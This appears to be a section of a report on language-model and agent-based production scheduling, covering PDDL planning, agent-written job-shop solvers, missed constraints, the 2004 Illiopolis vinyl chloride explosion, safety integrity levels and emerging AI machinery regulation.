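La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar approach with PDDL in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*. A language model writes both the domain and the problem file from a description in ordinary language. Conventional software computes a plan, a validator reports errors, and other agents revise the files up to four times. The validator checks the plan against the PDDL files the model wrote, so it can't find a rule that the model left out.

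On four sets of tasks from PlanBench, GPT-5.4 working alone solved 7% to 49% of the tasks, depending on the set. With the agents and the planner, it solved 100% on three sets and 90% on the fourth. But the smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% alone on the same sets, so GPT-5.4 probably ran with little or no reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the planner. For a model that already orders actions well, a planner mainly adds a guarantee that the plan is valid, and only if the PDDL is right.

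The agents helped much less with calendars, meetings and trips, where the hard part is fitting everything into limited time. GPT-5.4's results changed by at most four percentage points in either direction. La Malfa and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to grade the answers, and the results varied by up to 12 points when it graded the same answers three times, so differences this small are weak evidence of a real change.

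In the trip tasks, the benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both cities. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure, and a planner can't correct that definition. GPT-5.4 probably counts it the same way, since it solved 5.3% of the trips alone and 3.3% with the planner.

A model can also do worse when it translates a problem for a solver than when it solves the problem itself. On Sokoban puzzles with long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% by writing the moves itself and 20% by writing PDDL for a planner. A plant should therefore compare both methods on its own problems rather than assume that a solver always helps.

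### Finding a missing rule

A formulation can pass many tests while missing a rule, because a rule affects the result only when it excludes an otherwise better schedule. Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues recommend checkers that are independent of the solver, since a plant has no reference result to compare with. Such a checker finds a missing rule only if its rules come from the plant's documents, not from the language model's formulation.

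Engineers can also design a test problem for each rule in which leaving out the rule changes the answer. For the 3-minute rule, they could close the glue station from minute 12 to minute 19. If part B were glued before the closure, it would wait too long for the oven, so the best valid schedule glues it from 19 to 21 and ends at minute 29. With a formulation that omits the 3-minute rule, the solver would still glue part B from 9 to 11 and finish at minute 27. An engineer who knows that the answer is 29 would see the error.

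These tests need to run again after every change to the formulation, so they would have to run for every order if a language model writes a new formulation each time. The Hamburg design has an advantage because its capability model changes only after an approved repair.

### Agents that write their own solver

A coding agent can write its own complete search program instead of using an existing solver. Albrecht and colleagues let Claude models do this for well-known scheduling problems. The best-studied group is ten job shops, each with 100 jobs and 1,000 machines, or 100,000 operations per problem. No schedule can be shorter than its longest job, so the researchers used that job's length as a lower bound on the makespan.

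In the first of these problems, machines are idle about 90% of the time, while most jobs have almost no room for delay. The most successful agent started with a simple schedule of 593,321 time units. It wrote four programs that tried to shorten the schedule, and after most of an hour the best had saved fewer than 500 units. The agent's next program fixes a target makespan and gives every operation a window of permitted start times. If a job needs 500,000 units and the target is 527,000, each of its operations may start up to 27,000 units later than it would if the job ran without a pause. No job can miss the target if its operations start within these windows, so the program only has to remove the conflicts between operations on the same machine. Whenever it succeeds, it lowers the target and tries again.

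The new program reached 527,000 after about 77 minutes. The previous best schedule, from the commercial solver OptalCP, was 533,080 and had taken three hours with 16 workers. The researchers then ran the agent's program unchanged on all ten job shops, using the same computer and time limits as for CP Optimizer and another commercial solver, Hexaly. Its schedules ended 0.0% to 1.8% above the lower bound, compared with 2.6% to 5.8% for CP Optimizer and 2.4% to 4.4% for Hexaly. On two of the ten problems it reached the bound, which proves those schedules optimal. In a later session, an agent spent 24 hours improving the program, which then reached the bound on two more.

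The commercial solvers ran with standard models and default settings, so an expert could probably have improved their results. On other types of problem, the gap was smaller or reversed.

| Problems | Agent-written solver | CP Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 32 open job shops with a choice of machines, 20 minutes each | 0.34% above the best known schedules on average | 0.79% above |
| 10 job shops in which two transport vehicles are the bottleneck | better on 9, equal on 1 | published results |
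| 21 job shops in which the machines are the bottleneck | worse on 20, equal on 1 | published results of a method based on CP Optimizer |

The program for the last two groups was the same. Its search mostly rearranges vehicle routes, because the agent had found that the vehicles were almost never idle in good schedules. Where the machines cause the delays, rearranging routes can't shorten the schedule, so a plant whose bottleneck moves from one area to another might do better with a general solver.

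The independent checkers also found errors in earlier research. For the problems with vehicles, new lower bounds showed that eleven published makespans were shorter than any valid schedule. Two other published schedules assigned an operation to a machine that couldn't perform it. The faulty results came from conventional methods and a machine-learning method, not from language models.

The study gave the agents a precise description of every rule and the data in a standard format, so it didn't test whether they could work out the rules from ordinary language, which a plant would also need. The rules were also few and simple, mainly the order of operations and a limit of one operation at a time on each machine. The results show that agents can search extremely well once the problem is clear, but give little evidence of how often an agent would overlook a maximum waiting time in a plant's documentation.

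### One session or a lasting program

On the first large job shop, Albrecht and colleagues compared asking an agent for a single schedule with keeping the program it writes.

| | New session for each schedule | Program kept and reused |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new schedule | US$2 to US$23 | computing time only |
| Time for a new schedule | 18 minutes to 5 hours | seconds to 30 minutes |
| Makespans achieved | 527,000 to 554,332 | below 527,000 in all 12 runs |
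| New type of problem | the agent adapts | needs a new session |

One of the 16 single-schedule sessions stopped after 18 minutes without a schedule. The session that produced the reusable program cost about US$10.

If a reused program lacks a rule, every schedule it produces may silently break that rule, but engineers have to find and fix the error only once. An agent that starts a new session each day might forget a different rule each time. However, a reused program can become outdated when the plant changes. Suppose the power company lowers the limit in the two-part example from 14 kW to 10 kW. An agent that reads the current rules each morning would see the new limit, but a program with the old limit in its code would keep producing schedules that draw 11 kW and report them as optimal. Such limits therefore belong in a data file that both the program and the checker read, with a named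 person responsible for updating it.

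## What does a broken constraint cost in a plant?

The outdated program in the last example would keep drawing 11 kW in a plant now limited to 10 kW. The consequence depends on how the limit is enforced. If the limit is a clause in the supply contract, the plant pays a surcharge and may not notice for weeks. If a protective device cuts the power, the oven stops with a half-cured part inside. A feasibility rate counts either case as one invalid plan.

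### From a bad step to a loss

The table shows what would probably follow from five bad steps. The first four come from earlier examples.

| Bad step | What probably happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling 2 mm deep on a module that accepts 5 to 10 mm | The module rejects the job | A delay |
| Moving a carrier to an occupied conveyor segment | A sensor blocks the move, or the carriers collide | A stopped line or damaged equipment |
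| Running the drill and the oven together | The power supply may cut out | A stopped line and a spoiled part |
| Letting a glued part wait 8 minutes instead of 3 | Nothing at first | A weak joint that an inspector or a customer finds later |
| Opening a valve on a vessel under pressure | An interlock holds the valve shut, unless someone bypasses it | In the worst case, lives |

When a line stops, the plant loses output and any parts that spoil, and it has to restart the line. A stop can also break other constraints. If the oven fails just after part B leaves the glue station, B's 3-minute limit runs out during the repair. Wafers in a chip factory can exceed their waiting limits in the same way, so one blocked move can ruin wafers several machines away.

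The glue error could cost more than the others because it wouldn't stop the line. If the line repeated the 27-minute schedule with the 8-minute wait around the clock, it would make 53 doubtful joints a day until somebody tested one.

### The wrong reactor at Illiopolis

People also take wrong steps. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007) documents one that an interlock at first prevented, at a Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, on 23 April 2004. The accident did not involve AI.

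The factory turned vinyl chloride, a highly flammable chemical, into the plastic PVC. After each batch, an operator washed out the empty reactor through an opening at the top, then went to the lower floor and opened a valve at the bottom to drain the water. An interlock held this valve shut whenever the pressure in the reactor exceeded 10 psi.

That night an operator was cleaning reactor D306. The investigators concluded that he probably went by mistake to D310, which was in the same position in another group of four reactors. D310 was in the middle of a batch at about 70 psi, so its valve would not open. He probably thought the valve was faulty. A previous owner had wanted operators to be able to relieve an overheating reactor, so an emergency air hose with quick-connect fittings could open the valve directly. The procedure required a supervisor's permission to use the hose, but the operator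 did not ask for it. The instruments showing D310's status were only on the floor above, and operators did not normally carry radios.

About 15,000 pounds (nearly 7 tonnes) of vinyl chloride escaped. The supervisor and other operators tried to lower the reactor's pressure instead of evacuating, and the vapour exploded within about five minutes. Five workers died and three were severely injured. Around 150 residents had to leave their homes, and three years later the company had not rebuilt the factory.

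In planning terms, the operator applied the right action to the wrong object. The cleaning procedure called for opening the bottom valve on D306. A generated plan can contain the same mistake, and a reader who checks only the order of the steps would miss it.

Both owners of the factory had warnings. In 1992 a hazard review by Borden Chemical, the previous owner, recommended replacing the hose with a system that needed a supervisor's key, but nobody did this. Borden's 1999 review recognised that draining a running reactor could cause a fire and injuries, but accepted the interlock, written procedure and training as sufficient protection. Formosa bought the factory in 2002. In 2003 an operator at Formosa's Baton Rouge factory drained the wrong reactor, and 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride escaped without igniting. About two months before the explosion, an operator at Illiopolis used the air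 hose on a running reactor without permission. The managers set a 1 April deadline for a safer design and missed it.

Chemical engineers use the term "independent protection layer" for a safeguard whose effectiveness they can measure and audit. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged that the Illiopolis interlock would probably not have qualified, because anyone could bypass it easily and without a trace. The written rule about permission would not have qualified either, because it depended on the same people whose mistakes it was meant to prevent.

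### Do interlocks make bad plans cheap?

Defenders of generated plans can answer that the Illiopolis interlock worked until a person bypassed it. It reacted to a pressure reading, so it would have blocked the same step from a language model, whatever reasons the model gave. If a device like this guards every dangerous step and the planning software can't reach the bypass, a bad plan only wastes time. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers this arrangement, in which safety functions without AI protect equipment that an AI system controls.

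Critics object that interlocks cover only some of the rules. Engineers install them against particular dangers, such as an open guard or excessive pressure. A plant is unlikely to have one that tracks how long glue has dried, whether paint had enough time between coats, or whether a batch went through its steps in order. For many rules about quality, sequence and timing, the only protection is a checker before the plan runs or an inspector afterwards. This objection seems decisive to me for scrap, because an interlock for each of these rules would need its own sensor.

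They also argue that frequent trips weaken protection. Similarly, Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, says the overall probability that a safety system fails can rise when failures of ordinary control equipment place more demands on it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, adds that false alarms from AI can stop production unnecessarily, distract operators and lead to further human error.

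Illiopolis suggests how safeguards might wear down. Operators there bypassed the interlock without permission twice in about two months. Investigators also found wooden blocks hanging beside the fire-protection spray valves, for holding them closed during maintenance, and a switch that turned off the gas detectors. Only the switch's position showed that the detectors were off. A planner that tripped an interlock several times a week for harmless reasons would give operators a motive to find such shortcuts.

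### Counting bad plans

Both arguments depend on how many bad plans there are. A plant that replans every hour makes 8,760 plans a year. If 1% of them break a hard constraint, that is about 88 bad plans a year, or one every four days. At the 35% rate measured for the best model in ConstraintBench, it would be more than 3,000.

Here is what 88 bad plans might cost a plant in a year, using invented but plausible numbers. Sixty of them trip an interlock and stop the line for 20 minutes each, for a total of 20 hours. Another 25 break a quality or timing rule without stopping the line, and each spoils an hour's output. The plant loses 45 hours of production, about half a percent of the year, plus the wasted material. If the planner also made every schedule 1% shorter than the old method, the plant would come out ahead on these 85 plans. But the time saved would not make up for the other three,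 which each contain a dangerous step that no interlock covers.

The next table shows how hard it is to prove that bad plans are rare. Its third column uses the 3/n rule from the section on classical planning.

| Share of plans that are bad | Bad plans at one plan an hour | Plans without an error needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 88 a year | 300 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 a year | 3,000 | 4 months |
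| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 a year | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 114 years | 3 million | 340 years |

If one of the first 3,000 plans is bad, the plant must extend the test to about 4,700 plans, with no second error, to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000.

The last row corresponds to one dangerous failure per million hours, a normal requirement for safety equipment. Ten identical plants sharing the test would still need 34 years. A simulator running a thousand times faster than the plant could finish in four months, but it would only find violations of rules programmed into it. At Illiopolis, a simulator without the air hose would have shown the valve staying shut every time.

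### What integrity levels apply to

The requirement of one failure per million hours comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the failure rates for each.

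| Level | Failures when called upon | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The middle column is for functions that are needed at most once a year, such as a valve that relieves a rare overpressure. The right-hand column is for functions that are needed more often or all the time.

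These levels apply only to safety functions. A safety function is an action the plant relies on to reduce a particular risk, such as holding a valve shut above 10 psi. If a light curtain stops a conveyor's carriers when a technician steps in to work beside it, the light curtain performs the safety function and needs an integrity level, while the planner that routes the carriers does not. If the plant removes the light curtain because the planner never sends carriers there during maintenance, the planner takes over the safety function and has to meet the level itself. This could happen without anyone deciding on it, if people come to rely on a planner that has always been right.

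IEC 61508 also requires a risk analysis to assume that a control system not built to the standard will fail dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years. A planner that makes one plan an hour and breaks a constraint in 1% of them would match that rate only if no more than one violation in 1,000 were dangerous.

The levels also provide a test of the argument about wear. If a level 2 interlock guards against an event that used to happen once in ten years, it would fail to stop the event once in 1,000 to 10,000 years. If a planner causes the event 88 times a year, the right-hand column applies, and the interlock has a dangerous failure once in 114 to 1,140 years. Because the event now happens about every four days, a bad plan would soon reach the broken interlock, so accidents become about nine times as frequent.

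That is a substantial increase, but the critics are right about frequent trips mostly because of how operators respond to them. If operators bypassed the interlock in just one of every 1,000 trips, 88 trips a year would lead to an accident about every 11 years.

For safety software, an integrity level determines how rigorously engineers must specify, write, review and test the code. They don't show that software meets level 2 or 3 by running it for centuries, because software faults are systematic. The same conditions produce the same failure each time, so engineers can't estimate a failure rate as they would for a worn relay. This approach works for a rule about one pressure reading, because an engineer can read the whole rule. It is much harder to apply to a language model, whose behaviour nobody wrote down as rules. Even if a model met the 3-million-hour test, an assessor would lack the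 evidence that this kind of review normally provides.

### What authorities and standards bodies say

On 3 December 2025, agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published guidance on using AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can give operators invented information.

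The sentence applies only to safety decisions, not to all planning with language models, and "safety" in this document always means functional safety. Deciding whether someone may bypass an interlock is clearly a safety decision, but choosing which order goes through the drill first normally is not. The guidance is also voluntary and creates no legal duty.

It also advises companies to ask whether an established technology would meet their needs before choosing a new AI system. For scheduling, that technology would often be a solver. It recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. It also recommends setting thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. But heavy reliance on AI can erode the skills operators need for manual control, so they need to practice it.

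The document also describes where AI usually sits in a plant, using a common scheme that runs from sensors at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Level 3 includes the software that manages production across a site, and the document mentions AI at this level that makes recommendations to operators. A language model that sent its schedules straight to the machines would go beyond making recommendations.

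Standards for AI in safety functions are still in preparation. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, describes risks and methods but does not set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and AI-controlled equipment behind conventional safeguards. A language model that drafts interlock logic for people to verify would fall into the second category.

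A successor, TS 22440, is to turn this into requirements. The British standards body BSI says it is needed because existing functional safety standards don't fully cover safety-critical AI, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt the technology. In *Artificial intelligence*, its entry for the first part, the German standards body DIN describes a document for use alongside the existing standards, so it would add to IEC 61508 and not replace it. The third part, which contains examples, was still a draft when ISO/IEC closed a comment period on 11 April 2026.

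The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. The high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act were also due to apply directly to some machines, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed that. The European Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

The same law narrows the definition on which these requirements depend. AI in a machine counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. According to the law's introduction, AI meant solely for tasks such as performance optimisation or automation does not perform a safety function. Most production planners fit that description. A planner whose errors can injure someone could still be covered by the second half of the definition,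 but only if the machine also belongs to a category that requires assessment by an outside body. In Northern Ireland, where the Machinery Regulation will also apply, the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reports the UK government's view that relatively few machines are likely to meet both conditions at present.

Trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, criticise the two-year gap and warn that narrowing the definition further could exclude critical systems such as AI-supported brakes on a forklift. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, is calmer about the transition in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), noting that the regulation's general health and safety requirements remain fully applicable, although the effect of the new AI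 requirements will depend on what the Commission writes. A planner sold only to shorten schedules will probably fall outside the AI requirements even after 2028, so the plant's own risk analysis will have to find the steps in its schedules that could hurt someone.
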